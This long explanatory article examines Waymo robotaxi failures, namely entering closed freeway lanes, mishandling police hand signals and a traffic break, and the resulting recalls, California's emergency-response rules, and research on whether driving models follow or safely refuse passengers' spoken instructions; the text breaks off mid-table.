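Outsiders usually learn little about why a driverless car makes a mistake on a city street. In June 2024, a police officer in Phoenix pulled over a Waymo car that had been driving in the oncoming lane. Waymo blamed inconsistent construction signs, which would fit with a street that no longer matched the car's map. The month before, federal authorities had opened an inquiry into 22 reports of Waymo cars crashing, possibly breaking traffic laws or behaving unexpectedly. They closed it after Waymo updated its software, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

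In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Waymo said it was investigating but does not appear to have published a cause. If U-turns were permanently banned there, this should be the easiest of the three mistakes to prevent, because deleting one link from the map would stop the software from planning that turn for any car in the fleet.

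The latest case is from the University of Texas campus in Austin, where a Waymo car drove the wrong way. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* lists it among the incidents the NTSB is reviewing, but gives no cause. The map may have had the wrong direction for the street, the car may have missed a sign, or the planner may have been avoiding something. Correcting the map would help only in the first situation.

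### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had to explain its freeway incidents in much more detail because they led to recalls. It began offering freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its engineers already expected trouble with roadworks. Baron reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software engineering director, told reporters at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that collisions there are more severe.

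The first six incidents were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The road authority must have known about these closures beforehand, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars off the ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

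On 18 May seven more cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. Where the speed limit is 55 mph, American guidance allows the cones along a closed lane to stand about 34 metres apart, which is many times the length of a car. Software that checks only for a path free of obstacles will find one, because the cones mark the lane as closed without physically blocking it.

One passenger, Elliot Slade, was travelling to San Francisco with his fiancée when their car sped through a construction zone with police behind it. He could see that the road was closed but had no way to tell the car. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes him as saying that he had seen the construction signs and lights, and that the car "sped up". *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026)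 quotes a post in which he wrote that he had felt "utterly helpless".

According to Waymo's filing, the 13 incidents happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

The two causes can also act together. Suppose the planner gives a penalty of 1,000 to driving in a closed lane and 200 to staying close to a merging lorry. If the software puts the chance that the next lane is closed at only 16 per cent, as in the example above, moving over has an expected penalty of 160, so the planner steers between the cones to get away from the lorry. Neither penalty is absurd, and the car would have stayed in its lane if the software had estimated a higher chance of closure. It may therefore be hard to tell which cause was responsible for a particular incident, even with the car's internal records.

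The remedy dealt with both causes. New software recognises construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it might be in one. Slowing down is sensible even before a zone is confirmed, because a car braking hard on a dry road needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph, more than three times as far as from 35 mph. Waymo also made operational changes to identify planned construction zones in advance and let remote assistants do more for a car that has entered one.

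All the cars had the new software by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return only on 29 July. The 25 June date may refer to trips without paying passengers.

### Eleven more after the fix

The remedy failed, and on 19 November Waymo filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes (26E086), covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

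The last three cases happened after Waymo had already tried to prevent them. On 6 November it changed the operating domain to make its cars less likely to enter closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports from the filing. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

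The published accounts don't explain why the first restriction failed. If it barred the cars only from closures that Waymo knew about, it wouldn't have kept them out of the others. A ban on all freeways doesn't depend on knowing where the closures are, but it also keeps the cars off hundreds of miles of open road.

The number of incidents per freeway mile may have fallen between spring and autumn, but Waymo would have to publish its freeway mileage to show that. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The cars probably drove more freeway miles in the second period, because the fleet was larger and Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the spring.

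The incidents also come in clusters. Five cars made the mistake on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. One reason is that the cars share their software, so if one misreads a closure, the next probably will too. A change to the map could still keep later cars from repeating the mistake if they are several minutes behind.

However, somebody has to notice the first mistake, because a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone can't report it. The warning would have to come from the road crew, the police, a remote assistant or a passenger like Slade, and reach the people who control the map within minutes.

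### California bans the cars from its freeways

Two of the autumn incidents led the California DMV to ban Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the DMV issued the ban on 11 November and that it covered both operation and testing. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, citing repeated incursions into active work zones.

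The order is a regulator's standing prohibition. It modified Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV had last approved Waymo's operating domain in California less than a year earlier, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026).

Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The taxis still run on ordinary streets, and Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* reported in late November that there was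 no date for freeway trips to resume. Waymo also had not finished the permanent remedy for the second recall when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo points out that none of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury. That is weak reassurance, because there were only 11. Even if the collision rate were as high as 24 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no collisions in 11 incursions. That calculation also assumes the incursions were independent, and some happened together. The people at risk are on foot in a lane where they don't expect traffic.

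The freeway ban makes trips between distant districts or to the airport longer, because the car has to use local streets. It may also make them less safe in some ways, since the car passes more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. For human drivers, freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. Still, banning all freeways was reasonable, because the DMV had already seen one software fix and one narrower restriction fail, and nobody could yet predict where the danger would arise.

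### Which rules can an operator send ahead?

An operator can send the car a rule in advance if somebody knows when and where it will apply and can add it to the map before the car's last chance to choose another route. For any other rule, the car has to rely on what it detects.

| Rule or event | Who knows beforehand | What the map can do | What the car must still detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent one-way street or banned turn | The road authority | Remove the links for good | Changes since the last update |
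| Turn banned at certain hours | The road authority | Remove the link during those hours | Changes to the hours |
| Planned lane closure | The road authority and its contractor | Keep cars away, or make the software expect cones | Where the cones really are, and whether the crew is early or late |
| Flood | Forecasters, roughly | Keep cars off risky roads | Water on the roads that remain open |
| Crash, debris or emergency repair | Nobody | Divert later cars | Everything, for the first car |

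Better information could help most with planned lane closures. The US Department of Transportation has a common data format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, that lets road agencies publish closures in a form software can read. But a published plan may show only that a crew can close the right-hand lane at some point between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. An operator could keep its cars away for all eight hours, or let them through and rely on their sensors to detect a closure.

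Better closure data alone probably won't get Waymo back on California's freeways. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Routing the cars around every planned closure would make them enter closed areas less often, but it would not show what a car does when it meets cones that aren't on the map.

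## Can a police officer or road worker direct the car on the spot?

A driverless car has to work out from its own cameras what a police officer directing traffic at a junction wants, because she is not on any map. Her signals override the lights and signs. Police use this method, called manual traffic control, after crashes, during power cuts and around big events. Road crews use a simpler version, with a stop-and-slow paddle. Waymo's cars respond to such signals, but in November 2026 the company recalled its fleet because one car had stopped for an officer and then moved off too soon.

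### From a raised hand to a stopped car

The software must first find the officer, who may be standing between lanes at night, half hidden by a van. Then it has to determine whether she has the authority to direct traffic. A uniform, a reflective vest, a lit wand or a patrol car parked across a lane suggests she does. But cyclists wear reflective vests too, and a plain-clothes officer may have only a badge.

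The software also has to read her gesture. A common method is to locate the person's shoulders, elbows, wrists and other joints in each camera image and join them into a stick figure. A neural network then classifies a second or two of the figure's movement. One image isn't enough, because a raised palm could be an order to stop or part of a wave. At 25 mph, the car travels about 11 metres during each second of movement the software needs to capture.

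The gesture may be meant for somebody else. An officer at a crossroads often holds back one street with her left hand while she beckons another with her right, and a waiting car can detect both gestures. The software has to infer which street each gesture is for from the direction of her head, chest and arm. Human drivers settle such doubts by looking at each other. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, calls driving "a social behavior" in which people study faces to judge intention and attention. With no driver to make eye contact with, the officer can tell only from the car's movement whether it has interpreted her gesture correctly.

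If the signal is for this car, it must take priority over the traffic light, which the car obeys at almost every other junction. But it must not take priority over everything, because a car that an officer beckons forward should still wait for a cyclist in its path. The car must also retain the order until the officer withdraws it.

The car must find the officer, judge her authority, read the gesture, work out whom it is for, override the lights and remember the order. A mistake at any of these six steps can make it respond wrongly. If each step works 99 times in 100 and the errors are independent, the car would get all six right about 94 per cent of the time (0.99^6) and respond wrongly to about one officer in 17. If each step works 95 times in 100, it would respond wrongly to more than one in four.

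A high accuracy figure for gesture recognition can therefore be a poor guide to performance on the road, especially if it is measured per image. Suppose the software labels ten images a second and mistakes "stop" for "go" in one image out of 100. While an officer holds the car for 40 seconds, the software labels 400 images, and the chance of at least one false "go" is 98 per cent if the errors are independent. Engineers can make the car wait for five "go" labels in a row, which takes only half a second and removes nearly all of these random errors. Waiting helps much less when the same glare or baggy sleeve spoils every image.

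### The crash of 8 May 2026

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash from Waymo's recall filing, 26E087. Officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection waved a Waymo car to a stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

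AutoSpies is a car-enthusiast site, and its account is second-hand. But Waymo's own summary, which The Straits Times reports, also says that the car followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* gives a different impression, referring to cars that "didn't follow manual commands". In this case the car detected the officer, treated her as an authority and interpreted her gesture correctly, but stopped following the order once she was out of sight.

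The published accounts give no times, but the order of events is enough to compare two ways of designing the software:

| What happens | Software that judges each moment afresh | Software that remembers the order |
|---|---|---|
| The officer signals "stop" | The car stops | The car stops, and the software stores "told to stop here" |
| Cross-traffic hides the officer | No order is in view, and the car waits only because other cars are in the way | The car waits |
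| A gap opens while the officer is still hidden | The car treats the junction as an ordinary one and moves off | The car waits |
| A vehicle comes out from behind an obstruction | The car is in its path | The car is still where it stopped |
| The officer reappears and waves the car on | Too late to matter | The car checks that the way is clear and goes |

The car behaved as the middle column describes, but its software may have had some form of memory. Tracking software gives each person it detects an identity number and usually deletes the number after the person has been out of sight for a while. If the software stores the order to stop with that number, it deletes the order too. Engineers could avoid this by storing the order with the junction instead of the person.

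The car also needs a way to cancel a stored order, because the officer may finish her work and leave while a bus is blocking the view. Suppose that officers hold a line of traffic for 40 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it in any second. The chance that the order still stands *t* seconds after the car last saw the officer is then e^(−*t*/40). After three seconds it is 93 per cent, so the car should not move just because it briefly loses sight of her. The chance is 47 per cent after 30 seconds and takes almost four minutes to fall below the 0.3 per cent limit from the earlier examples. Long before that, the car should ask a remote assistant to look for the officer.

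The cross-traffic that hid the officer was also evidence of her signal. If she was letting it through, she was almost certainly still holding everyone else, so the car had more reason to wait while it couldn't see her than the formula implies.

Waymo began sending out new software to fix the problem in mid-September, about four months after the crash, according to AutoSpies. It finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash, according to The Straits Times. Waymo was faster after the closed-lane incidents in the Bay Area on 18 May, when it had new software on every car in six weeks. It filed the manual-traffic recall on 19 November, after the work was done. AutoSpies attributes the timing partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. Rivers reports that the recall appears to cover the whole fleet, so the same mistake could presumably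 have happened wherever Waymo operates.

A crash of this type may also be hard to investigate. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's regulation on deploying driverless cars, defines their data recorder as one that captures sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision. If, 40 seconds before a crash, an officer gestured for the car to stop, the minimum record would begin too late to include her gesture. An investigator with only that record would see the car wait at a junction and then go, but not the officer telling it to stop.

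### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, the day Waymo finished that update, one of its cars failed to understand police who were not using hand signals. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, near John Daly Boulevard, to clear debris from the road. In a traffic break, Hogan explains, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which leaves the road ahead empty for workers.

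Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video filmed from the front row of traffic. The driverless car came up to the line of stopped vehicles, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. One patrol car swerved into the opening and blocked it. Rivers adds that the Waymo car was briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked that too. The car then stopped trying to pass and waited with the other vehicles.

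The incident doesn't show that the November update failed, because that recall concerns intersections. A traffic break is a different problem. Flashing lights on a police car can mean "pull over", "let me pass", "drive round me" or "stay behind me", and only the way the officer is driving shows which. The car's planning software also tends to favour empty lanes like those beyond the patrol cars, where a person would suspect that something is wrong.

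Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one in California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving with the lights on probably doesn't want to be passed. Koopman's critics say a good model could acquire this kind of common sense, but Waymo's software didn't have enough of it on this occasion.

The officers on Interstate 280 had several patrol cars and could physically block the way. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo about the incident before or afterwards, so the officers improvised. Hogan has seen a single trooper control six lanes with one car, but that trooper could not have stopped a robotaxi that kept going. At 65 mph, a car that got past would reach workers half a mile ahead in 28 seconds, so a phone call would be little help.

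### Should the car obey anyone who waves?

Hogan asks what happens if someone who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light. A car can't inspect a badge, and anybody can buy a reflective vest. The car can look for harder-to-fake signs, such as a marked patrol car, a row of cones or several lanes of drivers all obeying the same person. None of these proves that the person has authority, and other drivers can be fooled too. On East Oltorf Street, four drivers passed a loading school bus before the Waymo car did.

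The software doesn't need to be certain about a person's authority, because it can check part of the order itself. Suppose that one in 200 people who wave cars through red lights has no authority to do so. With the same penalties as before, 10,000 for a dangerous violation and 30 for waiting, going has an expected penalty of 50, so the car should wait. If the car also checks the junction with its own sensors and this prevents nine out of ten of the dangerous cases, the expected penalty of going falls to 5 and the car should go. The check is weakest where the view is poor. In the May crash, the junction looked clear to the car, but the other vehicle was behind an obstruction.

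An order to stop is safer to accept from a stranger than other orders, since a needless stop usually only causes a delay. But a person who can halt any robotaxi by raising a palm can also trap its passenger. The car could stop first and then contact a remote assistant to judge whether the person looks genuine. The assistant would see the same camera images as the car, but could also phone the police and ask whether they have anyone at that junction.

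The car can't follow some genuine orders. Hogan gives the example of an officer who sends diverted traffic onto a highway where the robotaxi isn't allowed. The *Order to Adopt* requires manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to be unable to drive themselves outside their operating domain. Since California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, an officer there who waves one onto a ramp is giving it an order that its permit forbids it to follow. The car can only stop and ask for help, perhaps blocking the diversion, unless the officer lets it go another way.

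### When the officer has to drive

Police can also drive the car themselves, as one officer did in Austin early on 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, a Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. In a bystander's video, a woman pleads with the car to go, and it doesn't respond.

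The officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video. He scanned a QR code on the side of the car with his phone to contact Waymo's specialists, as the company's training guide for emergency responders advises. He was able to get in about 30 seconds later. While talking to Waymo, he took nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes.

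By these timings, about a minute and a half passed between the officer's arrival and the car's departure, although the procedure worked as Waymo intended. In a few seconds, an officer could have told a human driver to move. The ambulance looked for another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports still called the incident "an unacceptable operational failure" and argued that a system that can't cope with lights and sirens in a crisis should be off the road until its maker proves it can.

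It is less clear whether remote help failed in Austin, because nobody outside Waymo knows if the car had requested assistance before the officer came, or what answer it received. Axios describes the car as stuck trying to do two things at once. Koopman told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through" new and uncertain situations, and that machine learning is at its worst in them. That explains why the car stopped, but the length of the delay depended on how quickly somebody could get it moving again.

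An officer can't drive away a robotaxi that has no manual controls, so its company would have to move it remotely or send someone to recover it.

### What California now requires

California has turned much of this procedure into law. The bill AB 1777 became section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, and the matching emergency provisions of the DMV's regulations came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The first four deadlines in the table come from FindLaw's text of section 38751, and the last comes from KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

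| Situation | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency official phones the company | Have a human operator pick up | 30 seconds |
| An official beside the car uses its voice link | Connect the official to a human operator | 30 seconds |
| An official sends an order to clear an area | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes |
| An official wants to begin sending such orders | Supply the information needed to do so | 30 business days |
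| An incident involves one of the company's cars | Give the DMV the details | 72 hours, or 24 for a serious case under "priority review" |

The 30-second limits cover only the time it takes to reach somebody, so a company can meet them while its car is still blocking the road. In Austin, the officer had access to the car about 30 seconds after he scanned the code, but the ambulance had to wait another minute.

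The operator who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, "or cause the autonomous vehicle to move" as the official directs. The section doesn't specify how the operator should make the car move. Tesla's staff could drive it slowly. A Waymo assistant could propose a path, but the car might reject it, and the official's order would then have no effect. A company may also be able to argue from the word "or" that one of the three abilities is enough.

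If a car has an override system that lets a person inside move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the system in an emergency and train them to use it. Trucks of at least 10,001 pounds are exempt from the rules on voice links and override access, but their companies must still answer the phone and obey orders to clear an area. A company that can't certify that it meets the rules on phone lines, voice links and overrides can't renew its permit or expand its operating domain, which could matter to Waymo when it asks to return to the freeways.

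A dispatcher, police officer or other first responder can issue an order to clear an area, identifying it by street address, junction or coordinates. Such an order is most useful in a long emergency. The Austin episode lasted less than three minutes, so a company that took the full two minutes allowed would have redirected later cars when the first was almost out of the way. Impostors should also be easier to detect than they are on the street, because officials and companies can agree on phone numbers and passwords in advance, though the section doesn't require any particular check.

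The DMV's early draft was apparently stricter. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, California DMV explains that commenters objected to requirements that went beyond the statute, so it aligned its definition of an area to avoid with section 38751. If a car enters such an area, the DMV may still restrict or suspend the company's permit, and it can now limit a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in certain weather.

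Police can now also report ordinary traffic violations by driverless cars. Officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in 2025 but had no driver to cite. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue its manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance", which must identify the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's licence plate. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as closing a long-standing gap in enforcement. Potter found no report of a citation after the traffic break on Interstate 280.

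In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company. He sees some merit in the argument that counting the citations is enough, but he cares about what happens as a result. A good count would help regulators find patterns that no single officer can see, as Austin's school-bus cameras did. But it would be incomplete, like any count of citations, and an officer who has just had to block a robotaxi with a patrol car may have more urgent work than reporting it.

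Texas police could already issue citations for a driverless car's traffic violations, because a 2017 state law made the owner of the automated driving system the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law. Austin's school district used that power against Waymo in 2025.

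## Can the car follow instructions in plain language?

Neither Waymo nor Tesla lets passengers steer the car by speaking to it. A police officer can block a robotaxi with a patrol car, but a passenger who notices a mistake, as Elliot Slade did in the freeway construction zone, can only speak. Some research models accept a sentence such as "the street ahead is one-way, take the next right" and turn it into a path. In tests published in October 2026, however, changing the sentence often barely changed the path.

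### What a passenger can change today

Waymo told Jalopnik that riders can alter the car's course at any time by changing their destination or adding stops in the app (*Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*). According to Waymo's help page *In-car features*, they can also adjust the cabin, call support or tap "Pull over", after which the car looks for a safe place to stop. Waymo describes all other controls as "off-limits", so a passenger can't choose the lane, set the speed or tell the car to give way.

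Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. The *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) lists much the same options for passengers: they can change the destination in the app, ask to pull over or call support. In imminent danger, they can also pull the door lever all the way up, which opens the door and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed, the car may pull over instead.

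Changing the destination is an imprecise way to change the route. A passenger who knows a street is closed could add a stop on a parallel street, but the software would still choose the roads in between. Explaining the problem to support can be slow. Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* describes a Tesla taxi that tried to drop off its passenger 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times. Support spent several minutes trying to redirect the car, and the operator asked the passenger whether he could change the destination on the screen himself.

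Waymo's new Ojai cars have a voice assistant, Google's Gemini. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), Gemini can pass on a request to pull over, but has no other control over the car's movement or route and no access to live driving data. A passenger could ask Gemini what a one-way street is, but couldn't use it to tell the car that a street is one-way.

Keeping the assistant away from the driving software is prudent, because even simple voice commands can go wrong. In *Misunderstood Voice Command Causes Crash In China*, Agent009 relays Chinese media reports about a human driver in a Lynk & Co car who tried to switch off an interior light by voice on a highway at night. The headlights went out instead. He repeatedly asked the system to turn them back on, but it replied that it couldn't, and the car hit a guardrail. The account is second-hand, but it describes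 a failure with a command much simpler than an instruction to turn.

### How a sentence becomes a path

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and words into a driving path. *Vega* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model in detail.

Vega's software splits an instruction such as "the street ahead is one-way, take the next right" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Two image encoders also convert recent pictures from the front camera into lists of numbers. The software represents the car's recent movements as small steps forward and sideways, with the change in heading at each step. It then joins all of this into one sequence, with the past images and movements before the instruction.

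The network then uses a mechanism called attention, which lets it use information from earlier items in the sequence as it processes each new one. Ideally, when it processes the word "right", it uses information from the part of the image that shows the side street. The design doesn't specify which street the passenger means, so the network makes that connection only if it learned to during training.

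The path starts as random noise. The network estimates how much of it is noise, removes some and repeats the process until a series of small movements remains. To give the sentence more influence, Vega compares its estimate with the sentence to its estimate without it and exaggerates the difference. In simplified form:

estimate used = estimate without sentence + *w* × (estimate with sentence − estimate without sentence)

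With *w* = 1, the sentence has its ordinary effect, and a larger *w* strengthens it. If the network has learned to ignore the sentence, the two estimates are the same, so the bracket is zero and no value of *w* helps.

Zuo and colleagues trained Vega on about 100,000 recorded scenes with instructions. They generated the instructions automatically, mainly by showing another model what the car did next and having it write an instruction to match. This is much cheaper than asking people to write them. But since each instruction describes something the car did, probably very few are impossible, illegal or based on a false claim, so Vega had little chance to learn when to refuse.

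Training on instructions and paths alone worked poorly. Zuo and colleagues think this is because a path is only a few numbers, which is too little feedback for a network that has to interpret images and sentences. So they also trained Vega to predict the future camera image. When the car turns right, the whole view shifts, so a model that ignores the word "right" gets thousands of pixels wrong as well as the path.

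### Where the example can go wrong

The car may mishear the passenger. *Vision and Language* (2026) warns that transcription errors can change an instruction's meaning without the passenger noticing. The car can guard against this by repeating the request and asking for confirmation, as the system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) always does. But if the question and answer take four seconds, a car doing 25 mph travels 45 metres and may pass the turn the passenger wanted. That system also reduces every request to "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", so it couldn't represent a request to turn right.

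Next, the car has to find the place. The "next right" could be a street, a driveway or the entrance to a car park. It also changes as the car moves. The car covers 34 metres in the three seconds or so it takes to say the sentence, so the street the passenger meant may already be behind it. "One-way" is ambiguous too, because the passenger hasn't said which way, and the car doesn't need to turn if the street runs the way it is going.

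Then the car has to check that the turn is legal. It can use an up-to-date map, which has no link for a barred turn. If a sign is too new to be on the map, the software has to read it and apply the local law. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls compliance inherently difficult because a driver's duties depend on the situation and the jurisdiction, as with school buses in Texas and Ohio.

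The car doesn't have to treat everything the passenger says as true. Suppose the passenger claims that the street ahead is one-way and asks the car to take the next right. If the turn is legal, the car can make it without checking the claim, and the worst result is a detour. But if the passenger claimed that the street was *not* one-way and asked the car to carry on, a false claim could put the car in front of oncoming traffic. As with a stranger's hand signals, the software can accept a request for more caution on weaker evidence than it needs for a request to lift a restriction.

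### Scoring a path and letting the model drive

Researchers test driving models in two main ways. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded scene and predicts a path, but no car follows it. A common score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted points *p* and the recorded points *r* at the same times:

ADE = (1/*n*) × Σ |*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ|

Comparing a model's path with the recorded driver's is a poor test of whether the model follows instructions. If the driver went straight, a model that follows an instruction to turn right gets a large error, while one that ignores it can get a perfect score. The expert-rated paths in Waymo's dataset of rare scenes avoid part of this problem.

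An open-loop test also hides mistakes that build up. If a model steers one degree off course, the car will be almost a metre out of place after 50 metres. In an open-loop test, the next recorded image still shows the road from where the original driver was, so the drift never shows. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car and has to continue from wherever its last decision left the car.

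*Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs its closed-loop test in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, on 220 routes, five for each of 44 kinds of situation. It tests whether the model follows instructions on a separate dataset called Action Dreaming. The separate test matters because a model can complete a route well while ignoring a passenger's requests.

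### Do the models do what they are told?

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a model conflicting instructions in two runs of the same scene, such as to turn left at a junction in one and go straight on in the other. Everything else was the same at the start of both runs, including the traffic and the simulator's random seed. A model that always turns left would follow one of these instructions but never both.

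The test used 64 pairs of driving tasks with opposite instructions in the CARLA simulator. The tasks ranged from turning at a junction to parking in a numbered space. Each instruction was worded in three ways, so every model had 384 runs and 192 chances to complete a pair. A program with access to the answers had completed both tasks in every pair, so every task was possible. The six main models completed 118 of their 2,304 runs, but for 110 of those successes (93.2 per cent), the same model failed when given the opposite instruction.

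A low success rate alone could produce a figure close to 93.2 per cent. If a model completes only 8 per cent of requests, and success at one has no bearing on success at its opposite, it will fail the opposite request for about 92 per cent of the requests it completes. The last column of the table shows how many pairs each model would complete if successes were independent in this way. I calculated that column and the whole-number counts from the published percentages.

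| Model and test | Requests completed | Pairs completed | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, CARLA | 31 of 384 | 2 of 192 | 1.3 |
| SimLingo, CARLA | 30 of 384 | 2 of 192 | 1.2 |
| LMDrive, CARLA | 47 of 384 | 0 of 192 | 2.9 |
| DriveMA-2B, Waymo's rare scenes, open-loop | 185 of 482 | 3 of 241 | 35.5 |

The models completed so few requests in CARLA that the number of pairs they completed doesn't show whether they ignored the instructions or just drove badly in an unfamiliar simulator. Alpamayo 1.5, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, learned from recordings of real roads, so it may have performed worse on CARLA's artificial images. With looser criteria for success, Alpamayo 1.5 completed 31 per cent of the pairs and SimLingo 36 per cent, so the models may have partly followed the instructions.

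The results on Waymo's rare scenes are much stronger evidence. The instructions were to stop or go, or to drive slowly or at normal speed. DriveMA-2B satisfied 38 per cent of them, but it satisfied both instructions in only three pairs, when about 35 would be expected by chance. One would expect this from a model that does nearly the same thing whatever the instruction. In a larger set of 441 pairs, the reference paths for the two instructions were 3.96 metres apart on average, while the paths from four models were 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart. Changing the instruction therefore moved the path by less than a tenth of the distance it should have.

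A high driving score can hide this weakness. You and colleagues also ran 30 pairs in simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for driving, but it completed none of the pairs. In one scene it received full marks both when told to keep its lane and when told to move left, although it didn't change lanes when told to. The driving score gives credit for progress within 5 metres of the reference path, and a lane is usually less than 4 metres wide, so a car can stay in the wrong lane and still score 100.

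A model can respond more strongly to instructions without obeying them. When given opposite instructions in the reconstructed scenes, the paths of a model called Impromptu-VLA were typically 3 metres apart, compared with 15 centimetres for Alpamayo 1.5. Yet Impromptu-VLA completed none of its 60 requests and was safe in only 30 per cent of them.

The wording also matters. SimLingo followed both "left" and "straight on" at two junctions in the CARLA simulator, but only with the first of the three wordings. These instructions were the closest equivalent of "take the next right". No model completed any pair of instructions in all three wordings. No model succeeded in any of the 504 runs with multi-part instructions, which required visiting places in order, falling back on a second option or returning to a remembered place.

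These results don't prove that driving models can't follow plain-language instructions. Zuo and colleagues point out that most existing models use language only to describe scenes or explain decisions, or accept only fixed commands such as "turn left", so many never learned to follow open-ended requests. Vega was designed to follow such requests, but You and colleagues' main results don't include it.

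### Can the car refuse an illegal order?

A model that follows instructions well must also be able to reject unsafe or impossible ones. You et al. tested six such requests: parking in an occupied space (twice), overtaking immediately when it was dangerous, following another car by less than a second, driving at 31 mph or more despite the speed limit, and cutting in dangerously. Alpamayo 1.5 took the forbidden action in two cases and stayed safe in only one. LMDrive stayed safe in five and never took the forbidden action.

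LMDrive's result is hard to interpret because it also failed to carry out 88 per cent of the ordinary requests in CARLA. A model that rarely follows instructions will rarely follow unsafe ones, even if it doesn't recognise the danger. To tell refusal from inability, researchers would need to pair each unsafe request with a similar safe one, which wasn't done for the six cases. Four of the six also required the car to do something useful instead, such as finding a safe alternative. None of the six main models managed this in any of their 24 attempts.

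Another approach is to screen the sentence before it reaches the driving model. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), a language model estimates the probability that a command explicitly asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law. The system responds as follows:

| Estimated probability that the command is unsafe | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Refuses the command |
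| From 0.2 up to 0.8 | Holds it until the passenger clarifies it |
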